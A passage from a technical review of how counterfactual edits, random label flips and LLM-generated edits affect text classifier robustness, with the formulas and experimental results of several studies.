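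However, other things changed along with variety. Chen and colleagues chose seeds from the ambiguous part of SNLI, which earlier research had found to be better training material. The second model had also been trained for the task, so its choice of edits may have added information from that training to the data. The results show that edited data can be better than ordinary data for sentence pairs, but not how much of the gain is due to variety.

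*NeuroCounterfactuals* reports a similar result for sentiment classification. Its method allows much larger changes than a minimal edit, requiring only that the new text keep the main concepts of the original, such as "film" and "source material". Training on these looser rewrites gave better results than training on machine-made minimal edits on every test set from another source. The rewrites still needed to be fairly similar to their seeds. A rewrite that shares nothing with its seed is just another training example, because the two have no common features whose link to the label could cancel out.

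Edited examples can lack variety when there are few originals to edit. *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, compares edited images with images that a model generates from scratch. It reports that the edited images were of better quality but lacked variety when only a small share of the data had labels, and that the generated images were then more useful for training.

Mixing edits from several sources also gives uneven results. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, trained RoBERTa on human edits, on edits by three language models, and on a mixture. For sexism, the mixture gave the best results on data from new sources, but for hate speech, human edits alone were best. The machine edits added variety, but many of them changed too little to alter the correct label, so the classifier was trained on wrongly labeled examples. One program changed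 "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist but was labeled not sexist in the training data.

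## What happens when only the label is flipped?

Flipping only the label adds an error to the training data, like those made by careless annotators and labelling programs. A classifier can tolerate a surprising number of these errors if they are random and the dataset is large, but it cannot learn from them which features to ignore.

### The arithmetic for two classes

Let p be the probability that the correct label of an input is 1. Suppose someone flips each label with probability r, regardless of the input and of the label. The recorded label is 1 if it was 1 and stayed, or was 0 and flipped, so its probability is

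p̃ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

When r is below ½, p̃ is above ½ exactly when p is. A classifier that learned p̃ perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one that learned p, but with less confidence. At r = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the best guess is the opposite of the recorded label.

With r = 0.25, the formula becomes p̃ = 0.25 + 0.5p. An input that is certainly positive gets a probability of 0.75 instead of 1, and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.55.

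The same formula gives a classifier's score against flipped labels. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped, a classifier with true accuracy A scores r + (1 − 2r)A. At r = 0.25, a perfect classifier scores 75% and one with 90% accuracy scores 70%. This effect may explain the image model's label-flipping scores in the heart-signal study by Han and colleagues.

A developer who knows r can undo the shrinkage, since p = (p̃ − r)/(1 − 2r). Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, describe the general version for any number of classes. It uses a matrix T, in which the entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that someone records label i as label j. If b_j is the probability that the model gives to class j, the corrected loss for a recorded label i is

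−log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ b_j.

The sum is the model's prediction of the recorded label, including any labelling errors. Patrini and colleagues proved in 2017 that minimising this loss on noisy labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones. The proof assumes that T is known, but it seldom is.

### Why random flips leave spurious features in place

In the linear model from the previous section, labels are +1 or −1, so flipping a label multiplies it by −1. Flipping a fraction r of the labels makes the average recorded label (1 − r)y − ry = (1 − 2r)y, where y is the original label. The covariance between the features and the label shrinks by the same factor, and so do all the regression weights. For example, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the weights from ⅓[μ_r, μ_s] to ⅙[μ_r, μ_s], so the classifier still relies equally on robust and spurious features.

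The same happens with the film reviews. If 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers that share to 65%. It also lowers the share for a robust word such as "dull", for example from 95% to 72.5%. A genre swap would lower only the share for "horror".

### Small samples, memorised mistakes and uneven flips

The result that decisions survive random flips assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset, wrong labels may outnumber right ones for some kinds of input. Suppose several training examples are so alike that a model can only follow their majority label, and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong 25% of the time for a single example, 10% of the time for five and 0.3% of the time for 25. When p is near ½, estimating it from flipped labels takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples as estimating it equally well from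 unflipped ones. That is four times as many at r = 0.25 and 25 times at r = 0.4.

A large neural network can also memorise the label of each example individually. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, cite experiments in which large networks fitted entirely arbitrary labels. However, Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, review earlier work in which networks learned the clean patterns first and the wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early. *Complexity Induction* (2026) describes research in which the middle layers of networks that had memorised wrong labels still held features that generalised, so the damage may be partly reversible even late in training.

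Augmentation can make memorisation worse. If a seed example has the wrong label, each label-preserving copy repeats the mistake, and five copies count in training as five independent pieces of evidence. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, argue from theoretical bounds that augmenting mislabelled data amplifies uncertainty, making training less stable and generalisation worse. Edited copies that wrongly keep the old label add further mistakes, which might reduce both robustness and accuracy, according to *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023).

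Real mistakes are also rarely spread evenly. Let r₁ be the share of true 1s recorded as 0, and r₀ the share of true 0s recorded as 1. Then

p̃ = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁)p,

which exceeds ½ only if p is above (½ − r₀)/(1 − r₀ − r₁). If annotators miss 40% of the positives and never make the opposite mistake, this threshold is 0.83. With equal numbers of each class, only 20% of the labels are wrong, but the classifier now rejects every input whose probability of being positive is between 0.5 and 0.83. Flipping 20% of both classes would leave the threshold at 0.5.

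### Flipped labels against typing errors

Li and Sen compared wrong labels with errors in the text itself. They finetuned three language models, GPT-2, Qwen2 (the version with half a billion parameters) and Llama-2 (seven billion), on 10,000 Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. In 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, they flipped the label, added typing errors to about 10% of the words, or added grammatical errors such as "the food were terrible". The typing and grammatical errors are label-preserving edits. All the models then labelled the same 1,000 clean reviews, with these accuracies:

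| Model | Clean data (%) | 20% flips (%) | 30% flips (%) | 40% flips (%) | 40% typing errors (%) | 40% grammatical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by 9 to 37 points, while the other errors had little effect. The comparison is uneven, because a review with a few misspelt words still contains most of its evidence, while a flipped label is wholly wrong. Li and Sen suggest that typing and grammatical errors can sometimes help a model generalise, but the largest gain for sentiment was 0.4 points, or four reviews in a thousand, which is too small to count as evidence. Because the test reviews were clean, the experiment also cannot show whether training on misspelt reviews helps a model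 classify misspelt reviews.

Llama-2's score of 95.1% with 30% of the labels flipped may not reflect a benefit from flipping, because its results varied widely between training runs. Li and Sen repeated the training at 40% with three other random seeds, which change the starting point and the order of the data. The three models scored 95.7%, which is slightly better than with clean labels, 83.5% and 27.2%. A score can fall well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two labels because these models answer by generating text and can produce something that is neither label. Before finetuning, Llama-2 scored 1.1% on this task.

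The formula helps to explain this instability. At r = 0.4, a review that is certainly positive has a 60% chance of being labelled positive and a 40% chance of being labelled negative. Predicting positive is still the best decision, but only by 20 percentage points, so small differences between runs can determine whether the model learns to do so.

The effect also depends on which labels are flipped. When Li and Sen flipped 40% of the labels at random, GPT-2's accuracy was 82.3%, but it was only 75.5% when they chose examples by their estimated influence on the model. The same 75.5% appears in their main results, which suggests that those flips were not random either. If so, the table overstates the harm from random flips, at least for GPT-2.

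Flipping labels also changes a model's internal representations in ways that accuracy does not measure. Li and Sen compared the representations of models trained on clean and on flipped labels, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Models trained on clean labels with different seeds scored at least 0.89. For Qwen2 with 40% of the labels flipped, the last layer scored 0.26 on reviews whose predicted label had changed, and 0.61 even on reviews whose predicted label had stayed the same. The changes were generally largest in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task.

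### Random errors and plausible ones

With two classes, a wrong label can only be the opposite one. With more classes, the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose 20% of the labels in a twelve-class dataset are wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong class gets 1.8% of the labels, far below the 80% that are right. If they all go to one wrong class, that class gets 20%. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks can learn to classify images even when most labels are wrong. This is possible when the mistakes are spread evenly, because the correct label only has to be more common than each of the others.

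Khan and Misri tested both patterns on Laya, a classifier that reads a message and picks one of several answers, such as the department that should handle it. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. In some runs, Khan and Misri replaced training labels with random wrong ones. In another, they replaced each chosen label with the wrong answer that models trained on unaltered labels most often rated as plausible. They left the test labels unchanged. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of characters.

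| Training labels | Laya, accuracy (%) | Laya, mean confidence (%) | Word-counting classifier, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| 10% random errors | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| 20% random errors | 83.5 | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| 40% random errors | 78.1 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| 20% plausible errors | 79.4 | 72.2 | 75.8 |

Plausible errors lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Khan and Misri used the test examples to find out which answers the clean models confused. The gap may also reflect how the errors are distributed, since plausible errors are concentrated on one wrong answer as well as being easy to confuse with the right one. Replacing each label with a fixed but arbitrary wrong answer would separate the two effects.

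Laya's confidence fell much faster than its accuracy, as expected. With 40% of the labels wrong at random, a model that had learned the recorded labels perfectly would be about 60% sure of a clear case, and Laya's average confidence was 54%. Part of the fall occurred because, after training, the program adjusts the confidence using examples held back from the training set, and these had wrong labels too.

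The 10% result is encouraging but uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4 and every result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The word-counting classifier lost 3 points with the same 10% rate of wrong labels, so a pretrained model may be somewhat less affected by them.

Mislabeled examples did more harm than missing examples. With 20% of the labels randomly wrong, the training set still had 2,270 correct examples, and Laya scored 83.5%. When Khan and Misri trained it on only 2,108 clean examples, it scored 87.0%. So a developer who could identify the wrong labels would do better to delete those examples than keep them.

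They also estimated how many clean examples would have given the same accuracy as the noisy set. With 20% random errors, the estimate was 1,098, or 39% of the full set. This is close to the 36% that (1 − 2r)² gives for r = 0.2, though the match may be partly luck, since most of the questions had more than two answers and random errors should reduce accuracy less on those. With plausible errors, the estimate was only 455. Halving the training set increased the accuracy lost to random errors from 3.4 points to 5.6.

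A second language model, asked to label the test examples, disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. On multiple-choice questions it disagreed 33 times, and in 16 of those cases it chose the answer that Khan and Misri had used as the plausible error. Mistakes by labelling programs may therefore do more harm than random flips at the same rate. Li and Sen cite a similar finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT was robust to artificial label errors but much less robust to realistic ones that depended on the text. The Laya results do not extend to new sources, because the same language model wrote the training and test data.

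### Flipping more than half

The formula predicts that a model trained on mostly flipped labels will learn to give the wrong answers. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, experimented with flipped labels on abdominal CT scans. A language model had read the radiologists' reports and marked each of 30 findings as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers flipped the "present" and "absent" labels at rates from 0 to 100%, trained a model in two stages and tested it on clean labels.

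In the first stage, an image network learns to predict the labels. In the second, it learns to match scans with their written reports. The model then diagnoses scans by comparing them with short texts. AUC measures the probability that the model ranks a random scan with the finding above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

| Labels flipped | AUC after stage 1 | AUC after stage 2 |
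|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| 20% | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 40% | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| 60% | 0.416 | 0.767 |
| 80% | 0.201 | 0.789 |
| 100% | 0.135 | 0.826 |

In the first stage, flipping most or all of the labels gave scores close to those expected from reversing a model's ranking. Flipping every label gave 0.135, while reversing the clean model's ranking would give 1 − 0.856 = 0.144. Flipping 80% of the labels gave 0.201, while reversing the ranking at 20% would give 0.205.

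With unlimited data, however, flipping 40% of the labels should leave the ranking intact, but here the ranking fell almost to chance. One likely reason is that many findings are rare. If a finding is present in 5% of scans and 40% of the labels are flipped, only about 7% of the scans labelled "present" actually show it, compared with 3% of those labelled "absent". The network has to learn the finding from that small difference.

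The second stage repaired most of the damage, even when every label had been flipped. Li, Ming and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but one possible explanation is that flipping every label preserves the information in the labels, since they still separate the same two groups of scans. The first stage could therefore still learn useful image features, and the model could learn which group was which from the unaltered reports. This would also explain why the second-stage AUC was lowest when 60% of labels were flipped and rose again towards 100%.

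Flips at these rates differ greatly from ordinary labeling mistakes. A radiologist checked 565 of the language model's labels. In 393 cases, both the radiologist and the model had given a definite label, and these labels contradicted each other in 28 cases (7%). In 25 of the 28, the model had marked a finding as absent when it was present, and such uneven errors shift the decision threshold. Many other errors involved the label "uncertain". Randomly changing every uncertain label to "present" or "absent" lowered the first-stage AUC only to 0.770.

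### Can flipping labels on purpose help?

None of these experiments shows a reliable gain from wrong labels that stay the same throughout training. The argument for deliberate flipping applies to a different procedure, which draws new flips at every step. With a flip rate of 10%, each example then has its correct label nine times out of ten, and the model has no fixed mistake to memorise.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, explain how this can limit memorisation. Suppose the model gives probability q to an example's correct label. A step with the correct label pushes q up with a force proportional to 1 − q, and a step with the flipped label pushes it down with a force proportional to q. The two balance on average when

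(1 − r)(1 − q) = rq, or q = 1 − r.

With r = 0.1, raising the model's confidence above 90% does not reduce the expected loss. Ordinary training keeps pushing confidence towards 100%, which can lead the model to memorise details that occur in only one example.

One theoretical result covers a small two-layer network whose inputs have two parts: a weak signal that determines the label and strong random noise that differs in every example. Under the proof's conditions, ordinary training fits the training labels by memorising the noise, and its error on new data is at least 24%. With fresh label flips at every step, memorisation stays bounded, the weight on the signal keeps growing, and the error on new data approaches zero as the number of input dimensions grows relative to the square of the number of examples.

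The effect also appeared in a larger network. Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,000 photographs with added visual noise, flipping 20% of the labels at each of 5,000 steps. This classifier was more accurate on test images than one trained without flips, and the gap widened as the images got noisier.

Label flipping may also improve robustness in a stricter sense, as resistance to inputs altered to fool the model. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *NoiLIn*, studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from such inputs. These models often become less robust to new attacks if trained too long. Zhang and Xu randomly replaced some labels with wrong ones in each pass through the data, and replaced more once robustness began to decline. This reduced the decline and improved generalisation, even for the best existing methods.

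These results don't establish that wrong labels are useful in themselves. Huang and colleagues chose conditions in which ordinary training leads to severe memorisation, with little data, much noise and thousands of passes. They compared flipping with ordinary training, not with stopping early. They also note that, on average, fresh flips are equivalent to label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to predict a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. Label smoothing doesn't require any wrong labels, although the two methods may behave differently during training.

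The evidence supports using fresh flips to reduce memorisation, but for fixed flips it shows only that models tolerate them. Even fresh flips have a different effect from a counterfactual edit. They discourage a model from memorising details that occur in one example, but "horror" and "dull" both occur in many reviews and predict their labels. Huang and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect flipping to stop a model from learning to rely on either word.

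## Can programs and language models write the edits, and who decides the new label?

A program can write thousands of label-changing edits without paid workers, who cost Kaushik and colleagues about 94 cents per revision. But if the program fails to change a text's meaning and still gives the copy a new label, the result is close to flipping only the label. Choosing the right label for an edited text has proved harder than producing the text.

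Most generators follow the same steps. They find the tokens the label depends on, replace them or add others, check which label now fits, and keep or discard the edited copy. For the review "A dull horror film with a wasted cast", a good generator would replace "dull" with "gripping" and "wasted" with "superb". If it replaced only "dull", the check should flag the copy, because a review of a gripping film with a wasted cast could be positive or negative.

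### Searching for groups of words

The simplest generators swap one influential word for its antonym, which can make the text contradict itself. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, give the example of a critic who calls a film "interesting and important". Replacing only "interesting" produces "boring and important". Their program therefore looks for groups of words to change together.

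It starts from a classifier finetuned on ordinary data. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Han and colleagues applied to heart signals, gives each word a score, and the program keeps the top 20% of words as candidates. It then tests groups of candidates by replacing each word with its antonym, or with a mask if it has none, and measuring how far the classifier's prediction moves. If p is the predicted distribution over the labels before the swap and q the distribution after it, the score is

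½ KL(q ‖ p) + ½ KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

Song and colleagues call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That measure actually compares p and q with their average, but both measures grow as the predictions move apart. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 95% probability of being positive, which falls to 70% after one swap and 5% after two. The single swap scores 0.26 and the pair 2.65, so the program ranks the pair higher.

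Testing every group would take too long, so the program uses a beam search. It keeps the two best single words, extends each with every other candidate, keeps the two best pairs, and extends those to groups of three. With ten candidates in a text, this takes at most 44 tests (10 + 18 + 16), compared with 175 for testing every group of up to three words. The program then makes one edited copy from each of the three highest-scoring groups.

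This search can choose the wrong words because it measures what the *classifier* relies on. If the classifier has learned to treat "horror" as a negative sign, "horror" may score highly, and the program will then mask the genre and leave the verdict unchanged. Plyler and Chi studied this mistake, in which an edit changes the wrong feature. Searching for groups of words makes the edit more likely to include the right words, but it can still include the wrong ones.

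Song and colleagues use the edited copies in a second loss that pushes the model's representation of the seed away from them, rather than adding the copies to the data with a new label. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on each of 12 datasets of reviews or abusive posts, and tested each model on four related datasets, including the one it was trained on. Their method had the highest average accuracy of five methods in all 24 cases. With BERT and DVD reviews, the average rose from 71.9% to 80.8%, while a method that swaps single words and gives the copies the opposite label reached 74.3%. With BERT and Kindle reviews, the gain was only 0.6 points. The new loss accounts for some of these differences, but accuracy fell when they kept the loss and searched only for single words.

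### Why a swap seldom reverses a long review

Even a group of three words is a small part of the IMDb film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used, which average 233 words and may express the same opinion many times. If a review contains seven unfavourable remarks, reversing three still leaves four unfavourable remarks against three favourable ones. A classifier that relies heavily on one of the changed words may change its prediction, but a reader would still call the review negative.

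Antonym swaps can fail in short texts too, when the swapped word doesn't determine the sentiment. Howard and colleagues give examples from an earlier antonym program in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. One reviewer complained that it was amazing the makers of a bad adaptation had the guts to call it *Wuthering Heights*. The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", and the sentence stayed negative. Another reviewer, who was keen on a game, wrote that "unfortunately" he had to rent a console to play it. The program changed the word to "fortunately", and the review stayed as favourable as before.

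Howard and colleagues avoid swaps by generating a new sentence around the original's main concepts. A language model finetuned only on reviews of the opposite sentiment writes the text, and the program searches for the text t that maximises

p(t | opening words) − λ × (number of missing concepts),

where λ is large enough that leaving out a concept is rarely worthwhile. The concepts keep the new sentence close to its seed, and the language model supplies the new verdict. The program worked on single sentences because whole reviews took too long.

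This method changed the sentiment more often than the word-swapping programs did, but not reliably. Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits without knowing the intended labels. Of those that kept the longest neutral opening, only about half had changed sentiment. Yet adding 4,732 such edits to 8,173 original sentences raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.4% to 92.2% on Amazon reviews and from 90.3% to 92.3% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. If half the edits failed, about 18% of the training set had a wrong or doubtful label.

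### Finding the words in other people's texts

A language model that edits without guidance tends to make the easiest change. In *CORE* (2022), Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence pair in which the hypothesis "My taxes are $135" followed from the premise. GPT-3 changed the hypothesis to "My taxes are not $135". Edits like this strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction, which Huang and colleagues found harmful.

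Dixit and colleagues instead supply GPT-3 with words from real texts. A retriever made of two BERT encoders, one for the seed and one for the texts in the collection, finds passages that could serve as counterfactuals. Its training pulls each seed towards a human-written counterfactual and pushes it away from paraphrases with the same meaning. If s⁺ is the seed's similarity to the counterfactual and s⁻ its similarity to a paraphrase, the loss is

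−log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))],

with the sum running over the paraphrases. Ordinary search would return texts that agree with the seed, while this loss favours texts on a similar subject that have a different label.

For film reviews, the retriever searched about 8 million sentences. The program reduced the results to a list of content words. GPT-3 then received this list, the seed, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had given their workers. For the tax example, the retriever found a sentence about someone's sister spending "over $2,000" on a computer, and GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". Among about 9,500 edits of sentence pairs, retrieval cut the number that used negation from 1,400 to 691.

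The table shows accuracy (in per cent) for DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, finetuned on IMDb reviews and 1,700 further examples of each kind.

| Added examples | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Contrast sets | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
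| GPT-3 edits with retrieval | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 88.5 |

The edits made with retrieval beat human edits on all three outside sources, but human edits did better on the two sets of edited reviews. Retrieval added about 2 points on tweets and SST-2 and nothing on Yelp. The ordinary Amazon reviews are a strange control because they lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points. The gap between them and the edits therefore probably overstates the benefit of editing.

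On HANS, a test of shortcuts in natural language inference, the choice of words mattered more. Accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with unguided GPT-3 edits and 72.6% with the trained retriever. When Dixit and colleagues replaced the trained retriever with one that matches keywords, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

These gains came despite many wrong labels. The researchers read 100 edits from each dataset and found that the assigned label was wrong for 41% of the reviews and 40% of the sentence pairs.

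### Revising until the prediction changes

CORE's editor has one attempt at each text, but iFlip, the method in Wang, Wang and Feldhus's *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (2026), allows several. A language model writes an edit aimed at a target label, and a finetuned classifier labels the edited text. If the classifier predicts the target, the program stops. Otherwise the language model receives feedback and revises the edit, up to five times.

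They tried three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced it, and a written critique by the language model. They judged the results by the label flipping rate, the share of N edited texts whose label differs from the original's:

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[y′ₖ ≠ yₖ],

where yₖ is the label of text k before the edit and y′ₖ the label after it, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if not. In iFlip, both labels are the classifier's predictions, so a flip need not mean that the correct answer changed. With more than two classes, the rate also counts edits that reach a label other than the target.

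iFlip, using a seven-billion-parameter generator and written critiques, had a flipping rate of 98% for film reviews, 74% for news topics and 77% for sentence pairs in which it edited the hypothesis. FIZLE, which prompts the same model once, reached 59%, 31% and 40%.

Much of this gain does not come from the feedback. On film reviews, iFlip averaged only 0.13 revisions, which suggests that nearly all the edits succeeded at the first attempt. When the researchers let the model retry without feedback, the rates were 96%, 74% and 78%, about the same as with written critiques. Pointing the model to randomly chosen words worked about as well as pointing it to influential ones. Feedback helped more when the model edited the premise. Written critiques raised the rate from 51% to 64%, but pointing to random words raised it to 67%.

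Stopping after the first success mattered much more. When the program kept revising, later revisions often undid the change. With confidence as the feedback, this lowered the success rate for film reviews from 96% to 68%.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the classifier will wrongly accept an edit. Suppose a generator cannot write a real counterfactual for some text, and the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of its failed attempts. If the first attempt and five revisions are independent, the classifier will accept at least one of them 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of the time. Something like this may have happened with news topics, where the program accepted edits that changed BERT's prediction. When RoBERTa judged those edits, the flipping rate with confidence feedback fell from 78% to 55%.

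### A high flipping rate does not make good training data

Wang, Wang and Feldhus also finetuned classifiers on the edits. The table shows each generator's flipping rate and the accuracy of a classifier trained on both its edits and the original examples. The sentence pairs in the table are those with edited hypotheses.

| Source of edits | Film reviews: flip rate | Accuracy | News topics: flip rate | Accuracy | Sentence pairs: flip rate | Accuracy |
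|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 77.9% | – | 66.9% | – | 40.9% |
| CGG | 88.5% | 61.4% | 51.0% | 46.3% | 25.3% | 32.8% |
| FIZLE | 58.5% | 79.9% | 30.8% | 72.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0% | 91.9% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 48.7% | 36.4% |
| iFlip, written critiques | 98.4% | 90.7% | 73.5% | 81.8% | 77.0% | 37.5% |
| People | – | 92.7% | – | – | – | 58.4% |

CGG, which gives a language model the influential words to change, and Causal What-Ifs, in which the model reviews its own edits, changed the classifier's prediction at almost the same rate on film reviews. But training on CGG's edits lowered accuracy by more than 16 points, while training on edits from Causal What-Ifs raised it by 14. On sentence pairs, iFlip changed the prediction most often, yet training on its edits lowered accuracy slightly, while training on human edits raised it by 17.5 points. The most likely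 reason is that many of iFlip's edits changed the prediction without changing how the sentences relate to each other.

The classifier trained without edits had less training data and was also weak, scoring 78% on film reviews and not far above guessing on three-way sentence pairs. On data from other sources, iFlip's edits raised accuracy on SST-2 from 67.4% to as much as 84.8%, but lowered it on BBC news from 62.8% to between 42.5% and 48.6%, depending on the feedback. An edited news item may contain an artificial mixture of topics, which could explain why these edits helped on the original dataset but hurt on the BBC's articles.

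A language model can also be trained to write better edits that need no later revision, as *Macro* does for seven languages. The model writes several candidates for each text, and a program scores them on whether they change the model's own prediction, how decisively they do so, and how little they alter the text. The last score is 1 − d/|x|, where d is the number of single-character changes and |x| is the length of the original, so changing 20 characters out of 100 scores 0.8. Training then makes the best candidate more probable relative to the worst.

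This raised the flipping rate by an average of 12.6% (relative) over step-by-step prompting. For one model on a dataset of news topics and similar categories, the rate rose from 62% to 68%, with no loss of similarity to the original text. Training on the best candidates alone raised it to 71%, but those edits changed more of the text. The same model writes and judges the edits, which suits the aim of explaining that model's predictions but gives weak evidence about the correct label.

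The iFlip and Macro experiments use language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably fail less often, but someone or something would still have to confirm the label.

### What 200 wrong labels do

The easiest way to label edits is to apply one rule to all of them. Developers who use a label-changing generator can assume that the label always flips, and those who make small, supposedly harmless edits can assume that it never does. Both rules produce wrong labels, but the errors have different effects.

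Suppose a program makes an edited copy of each of 1,000 negative horror film reviews, all of which contain "dull". In 800 copies it replaces "dull" with "gripping" and reverses the verdict. In the other 200 it changes something irrelevant, so "dull" and the negative verdict remain. The table counts the original reviews and the copies together.

| Rule for labelling the copies | Wrong labels | Reviews with "dull" labelled negative | Reviews with "horror" labelled negative |
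|---|---|---|---|
| Always flip | 200 | 1,000 of 1,200 (83%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Never flip | 800 | 1,200 of 1,200 (100%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) |
| Read each copy | 0 | 1,200 of 1,200 (100%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

The rule that always flips gives 20% of the copies wrong labels and makes "dull" weaker evidence of a negative review, but it keeps "horror" perfectly balanced between the two labels. The rule that never flips makes "horror" look like certain evidence of a negative review and gives the classifier 800 examples in which a gripping film is wrongly labelled as having a bad review.

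This may explain how CORE's edits could help even though 41% of their labels were wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 edits had failed, 71% of the reviews containing "dull" would still be negative, and "horror" would stay balanced. The wrong labels also made up less than 3% of the combined data, because CORE's 1,700 edited reviews equalled only about 7% of the original training set. The same generator could do more harm if the original dataset were smaller.

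Checking each copy and discarding those that fail leaves fewer wrong labels but also less data. If a checker accepts 90% of the 800 successful edits and 30% of the 200 failed ones, it keeps 720 + 60 = 780 copies, and the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 7.7%.

### A classifier that reads both versions

A developer could check the new labels with the classifier they want to improve, but it is least reliable on the edits that could teach it the most. If it associates "amazing" with praise, it may label "this movie was supposed to be amazing" as positive, and training on that label reinforces the error.

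In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar and colleagues train a separate labeller that reads the seed, its correct label and the edited text together. It computes

y′ = h(x, c(x), y),

where x is the seed, c(x) the edited copy, y the seed's label and y′ the predicted label of the copy. The labeller does not need to work out the sentiment from nothing. It can learn that adding "supposed to be" to praise usually reverses the verdict, and apply this to other reviews. A fuller version also receives the original classifier's predictions for both texts, which lets it learn where that classifier tends to go wrong.

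The researchers used Polyjuice, a language model that makes eight kinds of edit, such as negation, insertion and reordering. For each of two tasks, sentiment and recognising duplicate questions, they had 1,000 training edits. They trained the labeller on 100 that people had labelled, and it labelled the other 900. The program also steered Polyjuice towards edits whose labels were most uncertain, since those should improve the classifier most.

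On both tasks, the resulting classifier was about as accurate on edited texts as one trained with 1,000 human labels. The paper gives the gain from using the edits as 18% to 20%. For sentiment, a simple average over the eight kinds of edit shows where it came from:

| Labels used in training | Average error on edited texts |
|---|---|
| No edits | 19.2% |
| Never flip, except for negations | 7.3% |
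| The original classifier's labels | 6.9% |
| Only the 100 human labels | 5.0% |
| 100 human labels and 900 from the labeller | 1.9% |

Training on the 100 human-labelled edits alone worked better than adding the rest with labels from either automatic rule. Those 100 edits also accounted for most of the improvement, although the labeller cut the remaining error by more than half. All the test edits came from Polyjuice, so the error rates are low partly because the classifier had learned the patterns in Polyjuice's edits. When Balashankar and colleagues left one kind of edit out of all the training, the error on that kind was between 5% and 13%, which is consistent with other evidence that a narrow variety of edits limits the benefit.

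Reviews from other sources give a better test. These are error rates for a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2:

| Training | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.2% |
| Edits, never flip except for negations | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| Edits, original classifier's labels | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| Edits, labeller's labels | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
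| Edits steered towards uncertainty, labeller's labels | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Reviews from the test source | 6.7% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

The second, third and fourth rows use the same number of edits, so the amount of data cannot explain why only the labeller's labels helped. Assuming that the edits left the label unchanged made the classifier worse on every source. With the steered edits, the classifier's error was close to that of one trained on about 3,400 examples from the test source. The paper's summary gives the reduction in errors on outside data as 14% to 21%, but its table implies 22% to 36%.

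The sentiment and duplicate-question tasks each have only two labels. A labeller with 100 examples would have more to learn on a task with many classes, or on one like natural language inference, where a small edit can change the label in many ways.

### Fifteen judges and 90 people

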